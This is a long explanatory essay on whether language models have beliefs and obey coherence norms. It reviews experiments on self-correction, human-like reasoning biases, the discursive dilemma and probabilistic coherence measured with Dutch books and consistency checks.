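Someone who thinks base models have beliefs could reply that Hofweber and colleagues' argument would also apply to human beliefs, with an implausible result. Natural selection shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, and some false beliefs help with both, yet nobody concludes that human beliefs are correct when they aid reproduction. It is more natural to say that brains help us survive largely by tracking what is true, so tracking truth became one of their functions, just as pumping blood is the heart's function even though evolution favoured hearts because they helped animals reproduce. Pretraining might work the same way. If a state lowers the loss *because* it is accurate, being accurate may be its function too.

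This reply works for tracking the state of a board game, but not for playing well. *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* (De Langis, Öncel and colleagues, 2026) recounts an experiment in which a version of GPT learned to predict legal moves in the game Othello and developed an internal representation of the board without being given one. Getting the board wrong would lead it to predict illegal moves, so training would select for accuracy about the board. But a language model that learns chess from text gets the same reward whether it wins or loses, as the forum post *We Shouldn’t Expect AI to Ever be Fully Rational* points out. If the players in its text blunder, training rewards predicting the blunder.

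So the reply probably works for only some of a model's states. Representing Paris as being in France helps a model predict text because Paris is in France. Where most writers believe a myth, a state that represents what people say helps prediction more than one that represents the truth. Coherence norms would then apply to a base model only on some subjects.

Goldstein and Levinstein argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) that language models meet key conditions of several theories of representation, including theories in which a state's content depends on what it was selected to do. Their argument is of limited help here because Hofweber and colleagues already grant that the models have representations but deny that these are beliefs.

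### Interpretationism

Some philosophers judge whether a system has beliefs by its behaviour rather than by the history of its internal states. According to interpretationism, as Lederman and Mahowald (2024) define it, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. They stress that very simple creatures could qualify, and that the view does not presuppose consciousness or intelligence. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) traces the view to Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett. For Dennett, anything is a believer in the fullest sense if we can predict its behaviour well by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires.

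On this view, the two developers' identical models must either both have beliefs or both lack them. A base model could have beliefs too, if assuming them predicted its output well. When it answers questions about capital cities, assuming that it believes Paris is the capital of France predicts its answers well. When it continues a flat-earther's essay, we predict its output better by asking what that author would write next. An interpretationist could say that the model has beliefs about the author, or that it has none worth mentioning and only continues text.

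Interpretationists attribute beliefs to predict what someone will do, which works only if she mostly acts sensibly given those beliefs. A few contradictions are compatible with this, but no set of beliefs would predict the behaviour of a system that constantly contradicted itself, so an interpretationist would stop attributing any to it and regard it as arational rather than irrational. Measurements of consistency would then help to establish whether a model has beliefs at all, as well as how well it follows the norms. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* includes a similar requirement in its test for beliefs. To count as beliefs, a model's internal states should be mostly accurate, fit together, occur across many subjects and help to produce its output.

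### Whose beliefs they would be

Suppose a model tells one user that a museum has always been free and another that entry fees paid for its roof. The model has contradicted itself if the beliefs belong to the trained model, the single set of weights behind both conversations. If each conversation has its own believer, the two believers disagree, and neither has broken a coherence norm.

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers favours something close to the second answer. He argues that users talk to "quasi-agents" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, using the prefix to set aside whether these are beliefs and desires in the full sense. He takes the quasi-agent to be a virtual entity tied to the memory of a particular conversation, rather than the abstract model or the hardware.

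A third candidate is a character the model plays, such as the helpful assistant post-training establishes or a pirate a user asks for. A character can last through many conversations or appear for two lines in one. If a user asks for a detective who keeps contradicting himself, the contradictions belong to the detective, not the model.

What we count as the believer affects what experiments can show. Researchers often put related questions to a model in separate conversations, so that one answer can't influence the next. Contradictions between those answers are evidence against the coherence of the trained model or a lasting assistant character, but they show little about a believer that exists only within one conversation. Hofweber and colleagues' credences raise the same problem, because a model may assent to p when asked the bare question and deny it after ten pages of discussion. A claim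 about what ordinary pretraining produces is most naturally about the trained model, so consistency across conversations should be relevant to it. But some variation occurs only because pretraining taught the model to imitate different people.

### Stories that contradict themselves

De Langis and colleagues studied a case in which a model's internal states and its answers do not match. They used 25 pairs of almost identical short stories. Psychologists had written 18 of the pairs for research on human readers, and de Langis and colleagues wrote the other seven with help from Claude. In one pair, Mary has been a strict vegetarian for ten years in the first story and has never worried about her diet in the second. In both, she then orders a cheeseburger and fries.

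The six models the researchers tested had all been post-trained, and two write a reasoning trace before answering. All six gave the cheeseburger sentence, and its counterparts in the other stories, a lower probability when it clashed with what came before. They also fitted a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from a model's activations which version of a story the model is reading. At the end of the critical sentence, the probe was about 80% accurate on stories not used to fit it, where chance is 50%. By the end of the story it was much less accurate, and for the smaller models it was close to chance.

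The researchers then asked the models to rate each story's coherence from 1 to 7, using 30 variations of the prompt. A rating of 4 is neutral. The mean ratings were:

| Model | Coherent stories | Incoherent stories |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.26 | 6.03 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.47 | 4.61 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 6.63 | 6.61 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 6.21 | 5.53 |
| Qwen3 8B (reasoning) | 6.17 | 5.00 |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B (reasoning) | 6.17 | 5.97 |

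Qwen2.5 7B rated coherent and incoherent stories almost the same. Llama 3.1 70B distinguished them, but its average rating for the incoherent ones was still on the coherent side of neutral. Writing a reasoning trace did not remove the problem, and the models' logic in these traces was often muddled. For example, they treated harmless details as contradictions.

The models appear to represent a norm without conforming to it. The clash registered somewhere inside them but had little effect on the ratings they gave. If training on ratings is enough to give a model beliefs, as Hofweber and colleagues hold, the failure would also count as irrational, since these models had been post-trained.

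The internal signal may, however, reflect surprise rather than contradiction, because the probes were much better at separating incoherent events from coherent ones than from events that were only unexpected. The models were also more sensitive to events that clashed with a setting, such as rain in the desert, than to people acting out of character, whereas human readers show no such difference. A model can learn in training that deserts are dry, but it can learn that Mary is a vegetarian only from the story. The weak signal at the end of the story is also ambiguous, because the information might still be stored at the earlier sentence, where the model could retrieve it. The sample of 25 pairs was small, and the models were much weaker than the best ones available in 2026.

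*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) reports a similar gap in how models make choices. The models behaved as if they weighed the features of each option by consistent priorities, but had limited ability to identify which features drove their decisions. For an interpretationist, gaps like these make it harder to say what a model believes, because the beliefs that fit its choices differ from those that fit its account of them.

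## What human text passes on: habits of checking, and human errors

People often check their reasoning in writing. They abandon one approach in a worked solution and try another, or begin a forum post with "wait, that can't be right". They also make many mistakes that nobody catches. A model trained to predict this text could pick up the checking, the mistakes or both.

Finding a human habit in a trained model doesn't show that the habit came from human text, because people and models might develop it independently. The evidence is much stronger if the habit changes when researchers change the training text.

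### Learning to check

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) made a change of this kind in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*. They trained two base models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on the number game Countdown, using reinforcement learning that rewarded successful solutions. Players combine given numbers with ordinary arithmetic to reach a target. For example, with 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with similarly low scores, but after 250 training steps Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%.

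The researchers looked for four habits in the models' working: verification (checking an intermediate result), backtracking (dropping an approach that has failed), setting subgoals, and working backwards from the target. Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen already did all four more often than Llama, and more often than a Llama model over twenty times larger, which seldom backtracked. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that already occurs in successful attempts, so it cannot strengthen backtracking in a model that never drops a failing approach.

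To test this explanation, Gandhi and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write attempts at Countdown puzzles that displayed chosen habits, and trained Llama briefly on these before the reinforcement learning. Llama then did as well as Qwen or better. Longer answers alone did not help. After training on two control sets that contained no reasoning, only empty working or filler of the same length, Llama finished at about 30–35%. In another set, every attempt displayed the habits but reached a wrong answer. Llama did just as well after training on these as after training on correct solutions.

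The result with wrong answers supports the view that a model can learn a way of working separately from any particular answers, as learning a norm would require. But Llama learned to check from examples in which the checking had failed, so at that stage it may have learned only what checking looks like. Only the later reward favoured checks that worked.

The reward also affected which habits lasted, and they seem to have lasted only where they helped win the game. When Llama had learned all four together, reinforcement learning strengthened backtracking and verification while the other two faded. Late in training, Qwen stopped writing remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high" and tried one combination after another.

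Countdown attempts written by Claude are hardly ordinary human text, so the researchers turned to OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages. They sampled 200,000 documents from it and a similar collection and found that backtracking and verification were infrequent even there, probably because people tend to publish the version that worked and leave out failed attempts. They then built two sets of 8.3 million tokens each from OpenWebMath, one from pages that showed the four habits and one from pages that barely did, and continued pretraining a separate copy of Llama on each. After reinforcement learning, the Llama trained on pages that showed the habits performed about as well as Qwen, while the other improved little.

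This is good evidence that models can learn habits of checking from text. But Qwen-2.5-32B had rewritten every page in both sets as a question, some thinking and an answer, so the experiment didn't train Llama on the pages as people wrote them. It also doesn't show where the smaller Qwen model got its habits.

In a related experiment, *First Try Matters* (2025) cut reasoning traces off after one to six reflections and kept the total amount of training text equal. Models trained on traces with more reflections were more accurate and wrote longer answers. Higher accuracy alone doesn't show that the extra reflections caught errors, since training on them could also have improved the models' first attempts.

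### Correcting planted mistakes

If pretraining teaches models to check, the habit should be visible before any post-training. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (Essential AI, 2025) tested 40 snapshots of the OLMo-2 models, saved at various points during pretraining. The researchers gave each snapshot questions from six datasets covering mathematics, code, logic and general knowledge. Each question came with a worked solution containing a planted mistake, followed by the word "Wait," at the end. One snapshot from early in training continued with "we forgot the cow!"

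In 231 of the 240 pairings of a snapshot with a dataset, the model gave at least one right answer despite the planted mistake. That is a very low bar, as some datasets had thousands of questions. More informatively, accuracy rose with the logarithm of the computing power used for pretraining, with an average correlation of 0.76 across the datasets.

The researchers also varied the cue on one set of mathematics problems. They tried no cue at all, and they tried "Wait, I made a mistake", which tells the model that something is wrong. Accuracy with a plain "Wait," fitted a simple formula:

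$$a_{\text{wait}} = e \cdot a_{\text{told}} + (1-e) \cdot a_{\text{none}}$$

Here e is the share of replies that explicitly acknowledge an error, a_told is the accuracy when the cue is an admission of the mistake, and a_none is the accuracy with no cue, counting only right answers that don't mention an error. Suppose e is 40%, a_told is 50% and a_none is 10%. The model's accuracy with "Wait," should then be 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 10% = 26%. So a model that acknowledged an error did about as well as one that had been told about it, and when it didn't acknowledge one, "Wait," made little difference.

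In human writing, "Wait," often comes before a correction, so a good predictor will tend to write a correction after it whether or not it has found anything wrong. Pretraining should teach this habit, but the habit shows only that the model represents self-correction. The results without a cue are harder to explain this way, because accuracy rose with pretraining there too. But the model might have ignored the faulty working and solved the problem afresh. The researchers define every right answer as reflection, so we can't tell from their figures whether the model corrected the working or started again.

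The models were worse at correcting their own mistakes. The researchers used only questions that every snapshot of a given size had got wrong, and showed each model its own failed attempt. The models made at least one correction in 154 of the 240 pairings. As pretraining went on, they acknowledged errors much more often (an average correlation of 0.72 with the logarithm of computing power), but their accuracy improved less reliably (0.36). The questions were hard by design, which could explain the difference. Another possible explanation is that the language of self-correction is easier to learn from text than the skill.

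### Believable conclusions

Text might also pass on human errors. Suppose that all students read, and that some people who read also write essays. It doesn't follow that some students write essays, because the readers who write them might all be non-students, but people often think it does. They are much less likely to accept the same argument with "are professors" in place of "write essays". Psychologists call this a content effect, meaning that people reason better when the logical answer agrees with what they already believe. In one older experiment, people accepted invalid arguments 90% of the time if the conclusion was believable.

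Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, gave new problems of this type to people and to five models, including GPT-3.5 and several from Google. The people and all five models were more accurate when belief and logic agreed. The most common mistake in both groups was to call an argument valid because its conclusion was believable. The problems that people found hard tended to be hard for the models too.

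The researchers also used a card puzzle devised by the psychologist Peter Wason. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. To test the rule, you need to turn over the D and the 7, because a D on the back of the 7 would break the rule. The 3 doesn't need checking, because nothing on its back could break the rule. Most people correctly choose the D, but many more choose the 3 than the 7. In one study, even academic mathematicians got this kind of puzzle right less than half the time. The puzzle is much easier when the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21 and the cards show "beer", "soda", 25 and 16.

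In the experiment by Lampinen and colleagues, people did not do significantly better than chance overall. The models were generally more accurate, but the realistic setting tended to help them more than it helped people. This advantage was statistically significant for three of the five models and marginal for the other two.

The models could have copied people's mistaken verdicts from the training text, or they could have learned, as people do, that believable conclusions are usually right, and then applied this where only the logic should count. Sound arguments in ordinary writing have true conclusions more often than bad ones do, so believability is some evidence that an argument is good. A model that is unsure of the logic may fall back on believability, just as GPT-4 seemed to fall back on common sentences when it decoded ciphers. If the second explanation is right, removing every logical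 mistake from the training text would not remove the content effect. The results don't settle which is right.

The models that Lampinen and colleagues tested are old, and later ones make fewer of these mistakes. In *(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2024) gave seven models twelve classic puzzles, including two versions of Wason's, ten times each. GPT-4 gave the right answer with sound reasoning 69.2% of the time. It made the typical human mistake in only 4.2% of its replies and a different mistake in 15%. For all seven models, most wrong answers were not the ones people usually give. The models also often gave different answers when the same puzzle was repeated.

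Such puzzles are famous, which makes the results hard to interpret. Many books and web pages that describe Wason's cards also explain the answer, so human text contains the correction as well as the mistake, and a model may have memorised the correct answer. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi also describe earlier work on OpenAI's models in which the smallest tended to give odd answers, larger ones gave the intuitive human mistake, and GPT-4 was overwhelmingly correct.

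More recent work suggests that some human-like answers persist as models improve. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) ran a large set of experiments from psychology and economics on several families of models. The advanced large models often answered questions about beliefs rationally, but larger and more advanced models gave more human-like answers to questions about preferences. One possible reason is that a question about probability has a right answer, which many textbooks explain, while text about preferences mostly records what people like. Telling the models to decide rationally reduced their biases, as we would expect if the instruction gives careful authors more weight in the mixture of authors that the model predicts.

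### Which stage of training the biases come from

These experiments mostly used finished assistants, so they can't show whether a bias came from pretraining or from later training. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tried to separate the two in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*. They trained two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets, Tulu-2 and Flan, which consist of example requests and answers. They trained each model on each dataset three times, changing only the random seed, which determines such things as the order of the examples.

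They then measured 32 biases by comparing answers to matched questions. To test for anchoring, for instance, they asked what share of a company's testing equipment to allocate to a new procedure. In one version, they first asked whether the share should be more than 74%. If the model gives a higher share in that version, it gets a positive score, up to 1. A score near zero means no systematic effect, and a negative score means an effect opposite to the one expected in people.

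Models built on the same base model had more similar patterns of bias than models trained on the same instructions. One measure of this is the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when models in each group are similar to one another and different from those in the other group. Grouping by base model scored highest, at 0.104, though even that indicates loose groups. Grouping by instruction dataset scored 0.028 and random grouping 0.014. Six models that other developers had made from Llama 2 and Mistral showed the same pattern.

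Itzhak and colleagues conclude that biases originate mainly in pretraining. But instruction training changed individual biases a great deal, as their scores for the original base models and the developers' own instruction-trained versions show:

| Bias | OLMo, base | OLMo, after instruction training | T5, base | T5, after instruction training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferring a certain outcome to a more valuable uncertain one | 0.00 | −0.13 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
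| Judging valid arguments by believability | 0.04 | −0.32 | −0.03 | 0.50 |
| Judging invalid arguments by believability | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.39 |

The base models barely showed most of these biases. The choice of instruction dataset could reverse a bias. OLMo trained on Tulu-2 showed loss aversion, which means giving losses more weight than equal gains, in all three runs (0.19 on average). When trained on Flan, it showed slightly the opposite bias in all three (−0.09). For some other biases, changing only the random seed reversed the direction.

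Itzhak and colleagues suppose that pretraining leaves a latent bias that later training brings out, which would explain how pretraining could matter so much when base models score near zero. That would fit the grouping, but they only inferred the latent bias from the models' later behaviour. The two base models also differ in architecture and size as well as training text, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the text. Copying from people should also produce biases in the human direction, but several of these biases aren't in that direction. For example, people tend to overvalue things because they own them, but OLMo trained on Tulu-2 scored −0.55 for this bias. So there is fairly good evidence that the base model influences which biases appear later, but much less evidence that models learned human errors from human text.

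### Consistent authors and an inconsistent predictor

Models can also contradict themselves when none of their authors did, as in the example of the three guidebook authors who disagreed about a museum. The same pattern can arise with any two claims, P and Q:

| | P | Q | P and Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author 1 | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| Author 2 | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| Author 3 | rejects | accepts | rejects |
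| Majority | accepts | accepts | rejects |

Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma.

The dilemma needs at least three sentences. Take k sentences that can't all be true together, although any smaller selection of them can. A consistent author has to reject at least one, so the average support for a sentence is at most

$$\frac{k-1}{k}$$

If each author is consistent, two contradictory sentences can't both be accepted by more than half of the authors. For three sentences that can't all be true, the limit is two thirds, as in the table, where the sentences are P, Q and "not both". With a hundred such sentences, 99% of authors could accept each one. So a model that accepted only what nearly everyone believed would avoid contradictions among a few sentences but could still have them among many.

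Betz and Richardson suspected that language models contradict themselves partly because they combine the judgments of many authors. They found that the model XLM-RoBERTa placed Warsaw north of Berlin, Berlin north of Paris and Paris north of Warsaw. Combining rankings that are each consistent can produce this kind of circle. If three people rank Ann, Bea and Cat by height as Ann–Bea–Cat, Bea–Cat–Ann and Cat–Ann–Bea, then two out of three put Ann above Bea, Bea above Cat and Cat above Ann.

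To test the idea, the researchers simulated 120 societies of 5, 15 or 25 authors. Each author had a consistent ranking of some of 200 items and wrote short texts in an artificial language that could express only which of two items ranked higher. The texts followed the logic of rankings. For instance, an author might write that A ranked above B, that B ranked above C, and then that A ranked above C. The researchers trained a separate model from scratch on each society's texts. To measure a model's credences, they blanked out the relation between two items and read off the probability the model gave to each way of filling the blank.

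Where more than two thirds of the authors had a view they could express, the models' credences were typically within about 0.10 to 0.15 of the share of authors who agreed. Contradictions in the models' beliefs were also about as frequent and severe as those in the authors' combined votes. But the models also added errors. In societies whose authors could express all their beliefs, there were pairs of items that no author had ranked. The researchers counted the vote on these pairs as 0.5, but the models' credences typically differed from that by 0.34 to 0.42, out of a possible 0.5. Some of this confidence may have come from chaining together different authors' rankings, but the models were generally more confident than the authors' votes warranted.

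For three sentences that can't all be true, this experiment counted a violation whenever the two lowest credences added up to more than 1. If two thirds of the authors accept each sentence, the two lowest credences add up to 4/3, which is a violation even though, as in the museum example, the credences are probabilistically coherent. The dilemma is a problem for a model that turns the credences into yes-or-no answers, and less so for one that reports the probabilities. But it doesn't explain all the incoherence. Betz and Richardson also measured probabilistic coherence in their 2023 experiments and found that further training improved it, so pretraining on consistent texts had left some probabilistic incoherence.

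Their remedy was to train each model on its own writing. At each of 600 steps, a program prompted the model to continue sentences it already tended to believe. The program kept the continuations to which the model gave the highest probability, blanked out the relations in them and trained the model to fill these in. For example, a model that believed Ann was taller than Bea and Bea taller than Cat might write that Ann was taller than Cat, and the program would then train it on that conclusion. Betz and Richardson report that this substantially reduced logical inconsistency and that each model's beliefs eventually stabilised. The models sometimes wrote sentences they had previously disbelieved, which suggests that they were drawing inferences and not just repeating themselves. In the later experiments, the same procedure helped models update their other beliefs in response to new evidence.

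So the models had learned rules of inference from the text but did not apply them to all their own beliefs until the researchers set up a procedure for doing so. The procedure relies on the model writing valid arguments, which was easier to arrange in an artificial language where every author did so. Betz and Richardson leave open whether it would work for models trained on natural language, and whether those models contradict themselves because they combine different authors' views. Greater coherence also doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a model that leans towards the wrong ranking could settle on a consistent version of it.

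### What people do and what they write

Text may be a poor record of how people behave. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (2025), Liu, Geng and colleagues compared GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and two versions of Llama 3 with a large dataset of human decisions. They asked the models to predict people's choices and also to choose as a person would. In both tasks, the models' answers were closer to expected value theory than people's actual choices were.

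Expected value is the average payoff, weighted by probability. Suppose someone can have $30 for certain or a 50% chance of $70. The gamble has an expected value of $35, so a person maximising expected value would take it, but many people would take the $30. A model that assumes people maximise expected value will predict that they gamble. Liu and colleagues add that people make a similar mistake when they interpret others' choices, because they also tend to assume those choices are rational.

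This might be because a model can learn more from text about the standards people profess than about what they do. People make most of their choices without writing anything down. When they do write about their choices, they often explain, recommend or defend them, which makes the decisions look more reasoned than they were. A model trained on this writing would learn how people describe human decisions, including the flattering parts.

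"Rational" here has the narrow meaning of choosing by expected value, however. Someone who prefers a certain $30 need not be incoherent, because the second $35 may be worth less to her than the first. Choosing by expected value is therefore not evidence that a model has learned coherence norms. The same caution applies to *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), which reports that models that write out their reasoning also maximise expected gains by default.

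A model that makes the same choices as people has not necessarily learned how people decide. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025) examined tasks in which a player learns about the options by trying them. The models' aggregate choices resembled people's, but the models responded much more strongly to the most recent outcomes than people did. Researchers who looked only at the aggregate choices would have concluded that the models had inherited a human bias.

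None of this shows that the models' assumptions about people came from their training text. At least three of the five models that Liu and colleagues tested had been post-trained as assistants, which may have taught them to give the answer a sensible adviser would give, even when asked what an ordinary person would do. If base models made the same overly rational predictions, that would suggest the text was the source. If their predictions were closer to people's real choices, post-training would be the more likely cause.

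## How well a model's judgments fit together

Researchers can check whether a model's judgments fit together even when nobody knows which of them are true. If a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, it should give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) use this example in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* and point out that if the model gives a lower chance, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, though the check doesn't show which.

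They first tried such checks on Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays far better than any person. Unless castling is possible, rotating or mirroring a board without pawns doesn't change who is winning. Leela rates positions from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. Its ratings of equivalent boards differed by more than 0.1 in 6.1% of 200,000 such positions, and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. Having the program search eight times as far cut the failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. So a system can be extremely good at a task and still sometimes contradict itself. The language models did worse. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 sometimes forecast that a sporting record would get worse from one year to the next, which is impossible.

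Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, extended this to ten logical rules and measured violations in money. They treated each model as a bookmaker and calculated the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against it. If the model gives a statement probability a and its negation probability b, the profit is

$$-2\log\left(\sqrt{a(1-b)}+\sqrt{(1-a)\,b}\right)$$

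A model that answers 0.5 and 0.6 loses about 0.01, while one that answers 0.89 and 0.01 loses about 0.06, even though each pair's sum is 0.1 away from 1. The loss from a given gap is larger near 0 and 1 because a small change in probability there is a large change in the odds.

The study tested models from 2024, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The more consistent models tended to forecast more accurately. For some rules, including the one for conditional probabilities, the correlation between consistency and accuracy was above 0.9, but for others, consistency was a poor guide to accuracy. When the researchers adjusted a model's forecasts to remove certain kinds of contradiction, other kinds remained and the forecasts became no more accurate. Consistency may therefore be a by-product of whatever makes a model forecast well.

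### The largest guaranteed profit

Checking a model's answers against a list of ten rules can miss contradictions that none of the rules cover. A theorem by the mathematician Bruno de Finetti covers them all. For any finite set of events, the stated probabilities agree with some probability distribution if and only if there is no Dutch book against them. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) uses this theorem to measure coherence. A computer searches for the most profitable Dutch book against a model's answers, and the profit is zero exactly when the answers are coherent.

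To calculate it, list the most detailed outcomes that the events distinguish. Let M_ij be 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 if it doesn't. Let p_i be the model's probability for event i and b_i the stake on it, which is negative for a bet against the event. The measure is

$$\ell_\infty(p)=\max_{\sum_i |b_i|\le 1}\;\min_{j}\;\sum_i b_i\,(M_{ij}-p_i)$$

The sum is the bettor's net gain if outcome j occurs. The minimum is the gain in the bettor's worst outcome, and the maximum is the largest such gain the bettor can get by choosing the stakes. The stakes can't total more than 1, because otherwise the bettor could double the profit by doubling every bet.

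This profit also equals the distance to the nearest coherent set of answers, measured by the largest change to any single answer. If the profit is 0.05, changing each answer by at most five percentage points is enough to make the set coherent.

In one case, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 that a stock's return would fall in one range and 0.3833 that it would fall in the next range up. It gave 0.8167 for the two ranges combined, although the separate probabilities sum to only 0.7833. At these probabilities, a bettor can buy a third of a unit on each range for a total of 0.2611 and sell a third of a unit on the combined range for 0.2722. If the return lands in either range, the bettor collects a third of a unit and owes the same amount. If it lands elsewhere, nobody owes anything, so the bettor keeps 0.011 in every case. Raising the first two probabilities by 0.011 each and lowering the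 third by the same amount would remove the contradiction.

Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models on 100 stock-days, each a particular stock on a particular date. They gave each model the stock's previous 60 daily returns and asked it to forecast the next one. They divided the possible returns into four ranges and asked a question about every combination of one, two or three ranges, 14 in all. They asked each question in a separate session, so the model had no access to its other answers.

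The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, about a hundredfold difference. The models' Brier scores, which measure inaccuracy, ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. More coherent models were generally more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91 between the two measures. Tomorrow's stock returns are hard to predict, which probably keeps the accuracy scores close together. Coherence doesn't depend on whether the future is predictable, so it can distinguish between models with similar accuracy.

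All 15 models learned largely from human text, so training on such text evidently doesn't guarantee much coherence. The models differ in size, later training and how much they reason before answering, and the experiment doesn't show which of these affects their coherence.

### The same questions, asked together

Andrews and Sarkar ran their further tests only on GPT-OSS-120B, which they chose because it looked especially coherent in early trials. Even so, a bettor could guarantee a profit of at least 0.1% of the amount staked on 48 of the 100 stock-days. Random variation explains little of this, because 95% of the model's answers were identical in all five runs. Rounding could account for a profit of at most 0.00005.

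The model became less coherent when the questions had more logical connections, for example when some were about two stocks at once. The profit used to measure incoherence can only stay the same or rise as questions are added, so the researchers also compared sets of equal size. The sets with tighter connections still gave higher profits.

They also added short remarks from the imaginary person requesting the forecast. Some had nothing to do with the stock, such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way" or a mention that the person's phone battery was at 70%. Most of the remarks made the answers significantly less coherent, and the worst raised the profit about tenfold. In one of the two most harmful, the person admitted ignorance about forecasting, then gave a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%. To see how such a remark could make answers less coherent, suppose a model would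 otherwise give an event 0.40 and its opposite 0.60. If the remark pulls each answer halfway towards 0.70, they become 0.55 and 0.65, which sum to 1.20. A coherent forecaster could treat optimism about a stock as evidence that it will rise, but would then also lower the probability of a fall.

Putting all 14 questions in one request cut the profit almost to zero, and rounding could explain the rest. Asking about an event and its opposite together also helped, but pairing loosely related questions made things worse. So the improvement came from seeing questions whose answers constrain one another, not just from seeing more questions.

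This suggests that, in this task, GPT-OSS-120B represents the rule that probabilities add up but follows it closely only when it sees the related questions together. It can then choose a probability for each of the four ranges and add them up. When it sees only one question at a time, it would have to arrive at the same four probabilities every time to stay coherent. A perfect reasoner with the same 60 returns would do that, but the request doesn't require it.

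Training on text from many authors could produce this pattern. *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) describes a small network trained on an artificial encyclopedia whose articles contradicted one another because their authors held conflicting beliefs. The network could still model the coherence of individual articles. Among texts written by people, too, a single page is usually more consistent than a library. A model trained on human writing might therefore learn to be consistent within a conversation but not across conversations.

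Some of the contradictions may also come from counting mistakes that differ from question to question. The model's answers became more coherent when Andrews and Sarkar told it how many of the 60 returns had fallen in each range, and much less coherent when they told it to count the returns itself.

### Two routes to one probability

A model can also work out the same probability in two ways, and the results should match. Suppose a newspaper reports that a factory will stay open, and the paper may be careful or careless. The chance that the factory closes depends on which it is:

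$$P(X)=\sum_z P(z)\,P(X\mid z)$$

Here X is the factory's closure and z is the kind of newspaper, careful or careless. This is the law of total probability, which also gives the mixture of authors. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026), a single-author preprint, tests whether models obey it when they have to infer z from records such as a newspaper's past accuracy. In one case, the newspaper has a 25.8% chance of being careful. The factory has an 11.4% chance of closing if the newspaper is careful and a 37.4% chance if it is careless. The overall chance of closure is 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 30.7%.

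Potash asked seven recent models for each of these numbers in separate calls. He then compared the direct answer with the one implied by the parts, measuring the gap in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). If the parts imply 30.7% and the model answers 35% when asked directly, the gap is about 0.2. Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points.

Models may give slightly different answers when the wording changes, so some gaps could be noise. To separate this from real incoherence, Potash asked some questions in three wordings. Let r̄_i be the average gap for case i over the three wordings, keeping its sign, and let σ² be the variance between wordings. The square of the persistent gap is

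$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \bar r_i^{\,2}-\frac{\sigma^2}{3}$$

Averaging over three wordings leaves a third of the noise variance, and the last term removes it. A model whose gaps scatter around zero would therefore score about zero, even if its answers were very unstable.

| Model | Mean gap | Persistent gap | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 500 |
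| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 1,100 |

The persistent gap gives more weight to large violations and is calculated from a smaller set of cases, so it can exceed the mean gap. It is statistically distinguishable from zero for GPT-6.1 Sol, DeepSeek, Gemini and Haiku.

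The two best models are off by less than two percentage points on average, which is good enough for many purposes. Gemini and GLM have the same mean gap, but GLM's answers vary mostly with the wording of the question, so averaging several of them would help. Gemini's contradictions mostly remain when the question is reworded, so asking again would not remove them.

All seven models had very small gaps on artificial cases that stated every probability and needed only calculation. The gaps were largest when the records used words such as "usually" and the event combined several claims. People tend to overestimate the probability of such combinations, and *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) found that models departed from probability theory in human-like ways. On Potash's combined claims, Haiku and DeepSeek also tended to overestimate, but Gemini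 tended to underestimate. If all of them had simply absorbed the human error from text, they should all have tended to overestimate.

Longer reasoning was not associated with better coherence. The two most coherent models wrote the least before answering. That comparison involves models from different developers, but Potash also compared different wordings of the same question within each model. The wordings that led to more reasoning did not make the gaps smaller or larger.

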